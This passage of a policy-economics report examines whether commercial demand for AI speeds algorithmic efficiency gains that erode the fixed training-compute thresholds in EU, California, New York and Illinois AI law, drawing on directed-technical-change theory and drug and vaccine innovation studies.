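# Demand-induced efficiency gains and the durability of compute thresholds in AI law

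## What compute thresholds are and how they can wear out

A compute threshold is a legal line, measured in arithmetic operations, that separates the most heavily trained AI models from the rest. Developers of models above the line take on extra duties, such as notifying a regulator or publishing a safety plan. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros). California's is ten times higher, at 10^26, and New York will have the same figure when its law takes effect in January 2027. These figures stay fixed until someone amends the rules, but training methods keep changing, so a threshold that covered the most dangerous models in one year may miss equally dangerous ones a few years later. Heavy commercial demand for AI may make this happen sooner, because it makes any method that saves computation worth more money.

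### Training compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. It is an amount of work, whereas a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 1.9 x 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed. At this pace a single chip would need roughly a thousand years to reach the European threshold and ten thousand to reach the Californian one, which is why developers train their largest models on tens of thousands of chips at once. Inference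 compute, the FLOP spent running the finished model for its users, does not count toward these thresholds, although for a popular model it can grow far larger than the training compute.

Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for what a model can do because the two have tended to rise together. During training, a model works through a large body of data and gradually adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers who wanted a better model have usually given it more parameters and more data, both of which require more operations. Researchers have found that as training compute goes up, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts, goes down along a fairly smooth curve. These regularities are called scaling laws, but they are observations about past models and are not guaranteed to hold for future ones.

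The link between loss and capability is less regular. Versions of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 x 10^22 FLOP, when performance rose well above chance. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for getting closer to the right answer. That may be right, but people who ask for a sum usually want the correct answer. Risk is even harder to predict from compute, since it also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept all of this and call training compute a very crude proxy for risk.

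Lawmakers chose compute anyway, mostly for practical reasons. A developer can work out a run's compute from the model's design and the amount of data before the run begins, and has good reason to, since it must secure the chips. A regulator can therefore ask for security measures during training, before there is a finished model to test. The count is also a single number that is easy to calculate, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model or its data.

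A high compute threshold also spares most universities and start-ups without a written exemption, because they cannot afford such large training runs. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million, and for a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. They assumed a rental price they considered optimistic and left out salaries and all the experiments before the final run. This protection weakens as chips get cheaper. One estimate they cite has the FLOP per dollar of machine-learning chips doubling every 2.1 years.

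Regulators still have to decide which operations to count. Training starts with a long stage called pre-training, in which the model learns from general data. Shorter stages then turn the result into a useful product, including fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They found that fine-tuning usually adds around 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of among general models, and they thought it impractical to recount every time somebody adjusts a model. The EU and the American states count the later stages too. By estimates that Heim and Koessler cite, changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, so a model can gain a good deal of ability while its FLOP count barely rises.

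### The lines that governments have drawn

The United States set the first such threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Companies had to tell the government about any such training, planned or under way. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. The general threshold was aimed at future models, and by July 2024 no company had officially reported a model above it. President Trump revoked the order on entering office in January 2025, which ended the reporting requirement.

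The EU AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models, meaning models that can serve many different tasks, to those with "systemic risk". A model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The provider must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may try to show that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission can also decide that a model has systemic risk based on other criteria, such as the number of users.

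These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. Enforcement began a year later. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover. Between those dates, EU legislators amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI but kept the threshold at 10^25, as shown in the European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026.

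California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. Anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish basic facts about each such model when they release it, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as the danger that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

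Companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must, in addition, publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments for every new frontier model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, noted that most of the law's requirements therefore apply only to companies that meet both tests, and that outside analysts then thought only a few models exceeded 10^26. The tiers are partly a compromise. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million and excluding models below the compute threshold.

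New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows California's law. The governor signed it in December 2025 and, in March 2026, signed an amendment she had negotiated with the legislature, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The current definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), use the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The duties, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), are also similar, except that developers have only 72 hours to report an incident.

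The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by then. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the portal opened in November 2026 and that fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois is the third state with a law of this type, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonized. The first Illinois duties begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin a year later.

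### The case for compute as a first filter

Under these laws, a developer whose model crosses a compute threshold mainly has to examine the model more closely and report what it finds. None of the laws forbids training a large model. Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds should be used for this and little else. They argue that a simple, crude measure should trigger light duties that a regulator can later lift, such as notification and testing, while more burdensome and lasting duties should wait for a better measure, such as the test results. The compute count would identify the few models worth examining, and evaluations of those models would then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt. Environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before they order a full risk assessment.

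Heim and Koessler object to starting with evaluations because evaluators can rarely prove that a model lacks an ability, a company can pick tests on which its model does badly, and full evaluations are expensive. Running them on every model to find the few that need them would defeat the purpose of screening.

SB 53 fits the idea of a compute threshold as a filter fairly well. In *Trust but Verify*, a report on putting the law into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law's aim as producing evidence about AI risks for later policy. The EU AI Act's duty to mitigate risks is, strictly, more than a filter should trigger, though Heim and Koessler believe that the Act's codes of practice can tie the heavier measures to test results.

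They were partly arguing against a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who had questioned whether compute tracks risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Their answer on risk is persuasive, because a crude first filter can still be useful, but it is less convincing on obsolescence. A threshold that is too high is a much more serious problem than one that is too low. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer runs some unnecessary tests, and in the EU it can ask for release from the category. If the filter misses a dangerous model, it may never be checked. The Commission's power to designate a model helps only if somebody has noticed the model. SB 53 has no comparable way to bring in models below its threshold of 10^26, and only encourages developers to report incidents with them.

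### Slipping under the line and climbing over it

A fixed compute threshold becomes too high when developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. It rises when, for example, researchers find a better model design or training procedure. If a capability takes 9 x 10^25 FLOP to reach and methods become three times as efficient, the same capability takes 3 x 10^25. After another threefold gain it takes 10^25. The EU's presumption covers only models above that figure, so a developer could build a model with that capability without triggering the presumption.

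Effective compute accounts for this gain by multiplying training compute by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. A developer who still uses 9 x 10^25 FLOP after the first threefold gain has an effective compute of 2.7 x 10^26, because matching the result with the old methods would have taken that much. The model's raw compute is below California's threshold, but its effective compute is well above it. Heim and Koessler nonetheless advise regulators against using effective compute for now, because its value depends on the choice of performance measure, nobody has agreed on one, and outsiders cannot easily check the result.

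Erosion is the fall over time in the training compute needed for the capability that a threshold was set to catch. People often confuse it with a separate complaint, that the threshold catches too many models. More models cross the threshold as training budgets grow. The compute behind notable models has risen about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that pace a developer goes from 10^25 to 10^26 operations in about twenty months. Cheaper chips also push more models over it, because they let smaller companies buy the same number of operations, but they don't change how many operations a capability needs. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

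Erosion is a reason to lower the threshold and crowding is a reason to raise it, so saying that the 10^25 line is out of date doesn't settle which way it should move. That depends on its purpose. If the aim is to watch whichever models are currently the most advanced, which is how Heim and Koessler read the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, the threshold should rise as those models advance. If the aim is to catch a particular danger, such as expert help with a biological weapon, the threshold should fall as it takes less compute to build a model that can provide that help, because the help remains just as dangerous when stronger models exist elsewhere.

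California's legislators seem to have wanted some of both. In their findings, they write of tracking the frontier and sparing the smaller companies behind it, but they also concede that those companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Even for a fixed danger, the rate of algorithmic efficiency gains is only an upper limit on how fast a threshold might have to fall. Society may learn to defend itself, against automated hacking for instance, and a capability that once justified scrutiny would then justify less.

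The remaining questions are whether demand for AI causes thresholds to erode, and how fast they erode. Developers who spend heavily on computation have a motive to look for savings, but researchers might have found the same savings out of curiosity, or by accident while trying to build something better. The pace matters just as much to legislators. They could leave a threshold until the next routine revision if the compute needed for a given capability halved every ten years, but if it halves every few months, the threshold can be out of date before an amendment passes.

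## What the theory of directed technical change predicts about training compute

The theory of directed technical change is the current form of an old question in economics, whether prices shape invention. It assumes that inventors seek profit and predicts which input, such as labour, capital or energy, they will choose to make more productive. For a compute threshold, the relevant input is training compute, and the relevant inventions are methods that raise algorithmic efficiency. The theory gives good reason to expect that demand for AI encourages such methods, but the strength of the effect depends on a few quantities that researchers have only begun to measure.

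### Why a firm would care which input it saves

The discussion began with the economist John Hicks's *The Theory of Wages* (1932), which argued that a change in relative prices spurs inventions aimed at "economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". Acemoglu's *Factor Prices and Technical Change* (2001) recounts Hicks's example. Capital in Europe had grown faster than labour for centuries, and Hicks thought this had naturally encouraged labour-saving inventions. The idea carries over easily to AI. If chips are scarce and expensive, someone will find a way to train a model with fewer of them.

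In 1960 another economist, W. E. G. Salter, raised an objection that is hard to answer. A firm wants to lower its total costs, and a dollar saved on machines is worth as much as a dollar saved on wages. When wages rise, the firm cuts back on labour until the last dollar it spends on each input brings in the same amount, and it then has no special reason to prefer inventions that save labour. By this argument, expensive chips would give an AI developer more reason to cut costs, but no special reason to cut chip costs.

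Charles Kennedy avoided this problem in 1964 by considering how much a firm spends on each input instead of the input's price. He assumed that a firm faces an innovation frontier, along which faster progress in saving labour means slower progress in saving capital, and that it picks the point where its costs fall fastest. A 1% cut in a larger bill saves more money, so research leans toward the input with the larger share of costs.

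*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If compute makes up the rest, saving 1% of compute cuts the total cost by 0.67%, and saving 1% of staff time cuts it by 0.33%. If Kennedy's frontier were a quarter circle, so that the squares of the two rates of progress add up to a fixed number, the developer would cut costs fastest by improving its use of compute twice as fast as its use of labour.

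In Kennedy's version, prices matter only through their effect on these shares. The direction of that effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, s, which measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs a firm uses when their relative price changes by 1%. If s is below 1, the inputs are complements. When chips become more expensive, a developer keeps using nearly as many, so compute's share of the budget rises and research turns toward saving compute. If s is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the developer switches away from chips enough that compute's share falls and research turns toward saving other inputs.

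But nobody in Kennedy's model pays for research. Firms choose the point on the frontier that gives the fastest immediate fall in costs. Acemoglu explains why economists of the time couldn't just assume that firms choose the point that maximises profit instead. A firm that doubles its labour and capital, and also doubles the productivity of both, gets four times the output. Under ordinary competition, such a firm always gains by growing, so no size maximises its profit.

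### The size of the market and the price of the product

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, closed the gap from 1998 onward by borrowing from newer growth models in which an inventor holds a monopoly over an invention and sells it to competing firms. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) identifies two forces that decide which inventions are most profitable. They can be illustrated with compute and labour as the two inputs, where Z is the amount of compute in use and L is the amount of labour. N_Z is the stock of inventions that make compute more productive, which for AI corresponds to algorithmic efficiency, and N_L is the stock that makes labour more productive. One product relies mainly on compute and another mainly on labour, and buyers combine the two.

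An inventor who improves compute earns a profit proportional to

p_Z^(1/v) x Z

where p_Z is the price of the compute-heavy product and v is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The Z is the market-size effect: the more compute firms use, the more they will pay in total for something that improves it. The p_Z is the price effect: an invention is worth more if it helps to make something expensive. Extra compute pushes these two in opposite directions, because it puts more of the compute-heavy product on the market and lowers its price.

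To see which wins, compare the profit from improving compute with the profit from improving labour. After working out how far the price falls, Acemoglu's equations give a ratio proportional to

(Z/L) x (N_Z Z / N_L L)^(-1/s)

The first factor is market size and the second is price. Inventors move toward whichever kind of invention pays better, and stop when both pay equally. If both kinds cost the same to produce, the ratio then has to be constant, and rearranging gives

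N_Z/N_L proportional to (Z/L)^(s-1)

The theory also gives the relative reward, meaning what the last unit of compute earns compared with the last unit of labour. With the inventions held fixed, it is proportional to (N_Z/N_L)^((s-1)/s) x (Z/L)^(-1/s). Putting in the result for N_Z/N_L leaves

relative reward proportional to (Z/L)^(s-2)

The table applies these formulas to a tenfold rise in compute relative to labour. Each entry is the factor by which the quantity changes.

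| s | Inventions for compute relative to labour | Relative reward of compute, old inventions | Relative reward of compute, after research responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.46 | 10 |

When s, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, is below 1, plentiful compute directs research toward making labour more productive, and scarce compute directs it toward using compute more efficiently. At exactly 1, the amount of compute does not affect the direction of research. When s is between 1 and 2, plentiful compute directs research toward using compute more efficiently, but each unit of compute still loses value relative to labour. Above 2, this research response is strong enough that compute becomes more valuable relative to labour as it becomes more plentiful.

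So heavy demand for AI can push research toward compute-saving methods in two ways. If chipmakers keep up with demand, compute becomes abundant, and the size of its market pushes research toward saving it, provided s is above 1. If they don't keep up, compute becomes scarce, and its high price pushes research the same way, provided s is below 1. In the other cases, such as abundant chips and an s of 0.5, the theory predicts a tilt away from saving compute. The tilt is only relative, because demand for AI also raises the total amount of research, and algorithmic efficiency can rise quickly while labour-saving tools improve even faster.

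Acemoglu developed the theory to explain wages. The supply of American college graduates grew quickly in the 1970s. Their pay advantage fell at first, as supply and demand would predict, but rose sharply in the 1980s. He argues that the larger supply of graduates had made it profitable to invent technology for them to use, and that this technology took some years to arrive.

Inventions can also build on earlier inventions of the same kind. Acemoglu represents the strength of this tendency with a number d between 0 and 1, which changes the exponent on Z/L in the formula for inventions to (s-1)/(1-ds), provided that ds is below 1. If s is 1.5, a tenfold rise in relative compute raises relative inventions about threefold when d is 0 and a hundredfold when d is 0.5. The sign of compute's effect on inventions stays the same, but modest differences in d change its size greatly, and Acemoglu thought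 that existing data could not determine d.

Acemoglu (2007), in *Equilibrium Bias of Technology*, proves under mild assumptions that a larger supply of an input always induces inventions that raise the value of an extra unit of it. This does not imply that abundant compute erodes thresholds. Software that lets one engineer manage twice as many chips makes an extra chip more valuable, yet each capability still takes as many FLOP as before. Only inventions that reduce the FLOP a capability takes erode a threshold, and when s is below 1, abundant compute favours inventions like that software instead. Acemoglu also shows that the result about relative inventions can fail once inventors can do more than make one input or the other more productive, which is another reason for care in applying it to thresholds.

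The second reason is that the case of s above 2, where compute gains value as its use spreads, arises only when one party chooses the technology and another chooses how much of the input to use. A firm that decides both will always buy less of an input when the input's price rises. AI developers are in between, because they devise many training methods for their own use but also adopt methods that others have published.

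### What a more efficient method is worth to one developer

Since developers mostly don't sell their training methods, it helps to look at what a method is worth to the company that uses it. Take a single developer with

profit = R x (A x T)^b - c x T

T is training compute in FLOP, c is the price of one FLOP, and A is algorithmic efficiency, so effective compute is A x T. R is demand, and b, between 0 and 1, sets how fast revenue grows with effective compute. With b at 0.3, an AI model with twice the effective compute brings in about 23% more revenue. The economic model is deliberately simple and 0.3 is only an illustration, but the model shows the incentives clearly.

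The developer raises T until the last FLOP adds as much revenue as it costs, which happens when b x R x (A x T)^b = c x T. The training bill is then a fraction b of revenue. If A rises by 1%, revenue rises by b percent, which equals 1% of the training bill. The developer can take this gain by training the same model with 1% fewer FLOP, or by training a slightly better model with the same FLOP. For a small change, the two are equally profitable.

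Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 FLOP run costs $70 million, so a 1% efficiency gain is worth about $700,000 on that run alone. Finding one can cost much less. Cunningham and colleagues report that contributors to NanoGPT, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, put the cost of their labour at roughly $2,500 for each 1% of speed. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a trick that works on a tiny model may do nothing for a huge one, but the difference between them would pay for many failed attempts.

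A developer may also save more compute on experiments than on the final run. By one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, final runs took 10% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and experiments took the rest. A method that also reduces the compute needed for experiments would be worth up to ten times as much to the company as one that improves only the final run.

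Solving for the developer's best choice of training compute gives

T = (b x R x A^b / c)^(1/(1-b))

With b at 0.3, tripling A multiplies T by about 1.6. Quadrupling R multiplies T by about 7, and the training bill rises by the same factor because the price of a FLOP has not changed. A 1% gain in efficiency is then worth about 7 times as much as before, which is the market-size effect within a single company.

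The rise in T after a gain in A is an example of rebound, in which people use more of an input because it has become more efficient. Better methods therefore push some models over a threshold while making it easier for others to stay under. Suppose the leading developer trains at 9 x 10^25 FLOP, just under California's threshold, and A then triples. The leader's next model takes about 1.4 x 10^26 FLOP and crosses the threshold. By the same formula, a rival with one-third of the leader's demand would choose 3 x 10^25 FLOP, which is enough to match the leader's old model. A regulator who looked only at the leader would see compute rising and might conclude that the threshold was working well.

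The size of the rebound depends on b. If b is 0.1, tripling A multiplies the chosen T by only about 1.1, and if b is 0.5, it multiplies T by 3. T always rises because, in the formula, revenue keeps growing with capability forever. But a firm that wants software to answer routine customer questions may stop once the model is good enough, and would then use the whole efficiency gain to shrink its training run.

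The model also treats A as belonging to one company. When a method leaks or appears in a paper, every rival saves on training and pays the inventor nothing, so each company invests less in research than would be best for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI might spread through the economy, has an optional setting for this problem, in which investors ignore part of the wider benefit of their research. The spread of methods also matters for thresholds, because it lets small developers nobody is watching, and not only the inventor, train with less compute.

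### Demand from users mostly falls on inference

So far R has stood for demand in general, but users of an AI product buy answers, not training, and each answer takes some inference compute. If a company serves n answers at q FLOP each and pays c per FLOP, its serving bill is c × n × q, and a method that cuts q by 1% saves 1% of that bill. Doubling the number of users immediately doubles both the bill and the value of the saving. The compute used to train a finished model doesn't change when more people use it.

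Demand affects training through the next investment decision. A developer that expects more customers can justify a larger run, and a larger training bill makes cheaper training more valuable. This effect is large in the formula above, since T rises more than in proportion to R. But it takes longer and depends on investors' expectations. Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investment pays for most of the spending at AI companies. R is therefore closer to investors' forecast of demand than to current demand. If investors lost confidence, the reward for cheaper training could shrink even while the number of users kept rising.

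Savings in training and inference are different enough that Cunningham and colleagues, in one version of their model, give each its own measure of efficiency and its own research. Progress in one can still help the other, since a more capable model can help researchers find cheaper ways to serve models, and cheaper inference lets a company run more AI systems on its training research.

Sometimes, though, reducing inference compute takes extra training compute. A developer can train a smaller model on much more data so that it matches a larger one and is cheaper to run. Companies with hundreds of millions of users have good reason to do this. They then use more training FLOP for the same capability, which keeps a model above a threshold it might otherwise have fallen below. High demand for AI is therefore not enough to predict how much training compute a given capability will take.

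### How much research buys how much efficiency

A strong incentive to save compute still has to produce results. Charles Jones, an American economist, proposed in 1995 a widely used description of how research turns into better technology. With A as algorithmic efficiency and E as research effort, it can take the form

increase in A per year = k x E^λ x A^(1-h)

where k is a constant. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work, so that doubling the effort less than doubles the output. The exponent h measures how much harder new ideas get to find as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k x E^λ / A^h. For that rate to stay steady, the numerator and denominator must grow equally fast, which means that

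growth of A = (λ x growth of E) / h

Efficiency, A, keeps growing only as long as research effort does. If λ and h are equal, A grows at the same rate as effort, so when effort triples every year, the training compute for a given capability falls by two-thirds every year. If budgets quadruple once and then level off, A ends up four times as high as it would have been, but its growth returns to the old rate. A boom in demand that stopped growing would therefore lower the compute needed for dangerous capabilities in one large step, after which the threshold would erode no faster than before.

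The ratio λ/h, the return to research, is the number to measure. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates it at 1.07 for AI efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If effort tripled every year, A would rise about 1.6-fold a year at the low end, slowly enough for legislators to pass an ordinary amendment, and about 16-fold at the high end, too fast for one. Tadepalli divides the observed growth of efficiency by the observed growth of research inputs, and most of the uncertainty comes from disagreement about how fast efficiency has grown. The theory therefore can't determine the speed of erosion by itself, but it can predict how that speed would change if research budgets grew faster or slower.

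Research effort combines people and compute for experiments, so the effect of a chip shortage on research depends on how well one can substitute for the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between research compute and staff at four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek). It uses 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, so Whitfill and Wu could check how far the companies shifted from people toward compute as relative prices changed.

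The estimate depended on what they counted as an input. When they counted raw FLOP, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes. When they instead counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, the elasticity was -0.10. These experiments had become more expensive even relative to salaries, because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. A negative elasticity makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is not statistically different from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra staff are useless without extra experiments.

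Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two results, and they acknowledge that their data are thin. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments suggests a ratio nearer nine to one. The error wouldn't affect the results if it were the same factor for every company and year, but if the true ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong, the second one badly.

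Their elasticity describes the production of algorithms, whereas Acemoglu's s describes the production of the final product, so 2.58 should not be used in the table above. It instead helps predict what happens when a company moves chips from research to serving paying users. If experiments and staff are complements, the move slows the company's search for better methods, and heavy demand could then delay the erosion of compute thresholds for a while. If they are substitutes, the company can hire more staff to make up for the lost chips.

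### When AI does part of the research

Research effort can also grow because AI systems do some of the work, which could speed up efficiency gains without further growth in demand. In Cunningham and colleagues' basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. They set out to measure whether this loop could keep progress accelerating with a fixed number of researchers and a fixed supply of chips. It could if the product of three numbers is above 1: the return to research, the gain in research effort from more capable AI, and the gain in capability from better algorithms.

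They set the first at about 1, assuming that efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. For the third they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI models, and estimate it at 6.5. The loop is then self-sustaining if each additional point makes researchers at least 15% more productive. To see how close AI companies are, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes both models, had reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even if it were right, the gain would be about 9% a point.

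Their September 2026 calibration thus puts the loop below the point where it runs by itself, though they believe it is getting stronger. A weaker loop still affects thresholds. Companies keep hiring and buying chips, and any help from AI adds to that, so effort grows faster than headcount and budgets suggest, and so does A.

Tadepalli reached a less settled answer a month later. In his model, AI can help more with research by becoming able to do more of the tasks, or by doing the tasks it can already do with less compute. Progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough, because the slower one holds back the other. This happened in 49% of his simulations, and the efficiency of AI was the slower of the two in 80%. He takes his rate of efficiency gains from studies that track the compute needed for a fixed task, but his model concerns the inference compute used to run AI researchers,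 where efficiency may improve at a different rate.

Cunningham and colleagues offer a reason why AI-driven research might come in bursts. Suppose training has two necessary stages that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated the compute needed for that stage, total compute would fall by only half, and progress would stall until someone improved the other stage. They also expect AI to get better first at tasks with easily checked answers, such as optimizing code. The compute needed for skill at mathematics or programming might then drop much faster than the compute needed for a danger that depends on abilities that are harder to check.

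The analysis so far assumes that A is the same for small and large training runs. *GATE* makes the same simplification and lists it as a limitation. If methods improve mainly at large scale, a developer far below a threshold gains little from them. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping once they get ahead of the available compute. Small models would then stay weak however good the methods became.

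They also suggest that incentives might have produced this pattern. Developers have been building ever larger models, so they had reason to look for methods that suit large models and no easy way to test others. If chips became scarce for a long time, the same researchers might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Cunningham and colleagues call this directed technical change, and list it among the things they have yet to build into their model. A shift toward small runs would be the worst kind of technical change for a fixed threshold, because the gains would go to models below it.

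## Evidence from other industries that demand and prices steer invention

Economists have tested the theory on drugs, vaccines, household appliances, cars, cotton mills and artificial limbs, where they can count inventions and see what buyers paid. Many report an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a 1% change in another. If the elasticity of invention to market size is 0.5, then 10% growth in the market leads to roughly 5% more inventions. The estimates support the claim that money changes what inventors work on, but they are much less clear on whether it speeds up invention as a whole. They also rarely measure the quality of the inventions.

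### Larger markets and new medicines

In *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966), Jacob Schmookler documented that sales and invention tend to rise and fall together, and argued that sales mostly drove invention rather than the reverse. He titled two chapters with his thesis that the size of the market governs how much people invent (Acemoglu and Linn, *Market Size in Innovation*, 2004). David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg objected in 1979 that such studies used "demand" too loosely, because demand explains every successful invention if it includes any need that an invention meets. They also thought that the studies neglected what science had made possible at the time.

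A further problem is that a drug's sales rise because it works, so sales and invention would move together even if companies ignored demand. Acemoglu and Linn therefore needed a change in demand that new drugs could not have caused, and they used the ageing of the American population. They divided prescription drugs into 33 categories and estimated each age group's spending on each category from a household survey from the late 1990s. They held those spending patterns fixed and combined them with each age group's actual income from 1970 to 2000. As the baby boomers moved into middle age, the potential market grew for drugs used by the middle-aged and shrank for drugs used by the young.

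They then counted how many new drugs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved in each category. When a category's potential market grew by 1%, approvals of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4%. Approvals of the 442 drugs with an entirely new active ingredient, a better measure of novelty, rose almost as much.

The figure of 4 is large because it is measured against the potential market, which changes only with the number and income of people in each age group. Acemoglu and Linn found in a separate survey of doctors that actual drug use rose by about 4% for every 1% rise in the potential market. So a market that was actually 1% larger had about 1% more new drugs, as their theory predicts.

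The result is sensitive to how drug categories are weighted and which ones are included. Acemoglu and Linn gave more weight to categories with higher spending. When they weighted all categories equally, the elasticity for non-generic drugs fell to 1.8, with a margin of error that included zero. Leaving out antibiotics had a similar effect.

Acemoglu and Linn ran another check that matters more for compute thresholds. Their main estimate compares drug categories within the same period, so it shows which drugs companies chose to develop. When they removed the controls for each period, so that industry-wide changes could affect the result, the elasticity fell from 3.8 to 0.22. They warn that other things also changed over those decades, so 0.22 doesn't isolate the effect of market size either. But it suggests that a growing market shifts research from one drug to another much more than it increases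 total research.

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, used a different method and estimated a lower elasticity, 0.23. They used sales data for 14 countries from 1997 to 2007 and counted only new active ingredients. To isolate demand that companies could not have created, they predicted each market's size from population, national income and the number of deaths from the diseases that its drugs treat. At an elasticity of 0.23, doubling the market brings only about 17% more new drugs, and each additional drug requires roughly $2.5 billion in extra revenue over a drug's lifetime.

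"Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation" estimates that it takes about $2.5 billion in additional revenue, on average, to bring about one more new drug. This is a little above what a drug had to earn to break even. Developing one cost about $800 million to $1 billion by the estimates of the time, and making and selling it took about half of its revenue, so it needed up to about $2 billion in revenue. The paper suggests that the elasticity of drug innovation to market size is below 1 because new drugs compete with each other, which lowers profits, and because companies have already made the easier discoveries.

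Dubois and colleagues also argue that an elasticity of 4 is implausible, because each additional drug would have to be cheaper to discover than the one before. This objection is much weaker once Acemoglu and Linn's figure is converted to actual market size, which lowers it to about 1, though that is still well above 0.23. The 0.23 estimate also has weaknesses. Dubois and colleagues had only 11 years of sales data, so they had to estimate the rest of each drug's earnings from the typical pattern in its class. A 2014 version of their paper gives elasticities from 0.03 to 0.32 depending on the method. A single elasticity for all diseases was 0.10, and 0.23 is the average when each drug class has its own.

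### How early in research demand is felt

Counts of approved drugs leave out what happens in the years before approval. Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, followed vaccines through each stage of development. She studied three American policies that made some vaccines more profitable, comparing the six affected diseases with 26 others from 1983 to 1999. A fund created in 1986 protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the government recommended the hepatitis B vaccine for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to pay for flu shots. None of the policies was meant to encourage new vaccines, and Finkelstein found no sign that companies had stepped up their work before the policies began.

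Companies had been starting about 0.5 clinical trials (tests in humans) a year for each affected disease, and the policies added 1.2 to 1.3 more. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted to the end of the data. The number of approved vaccines did not change for the first six years, then rose by 0.3 to 0.4 a year for each disease. She estimated that each extra dollar of expected yearly revenue led companies to spend about 6 cents more a year on developing the vaccine. She found no fall in trials for the other diseases, which suggests that the policies increased the total amount of testing as well as redirecting it.

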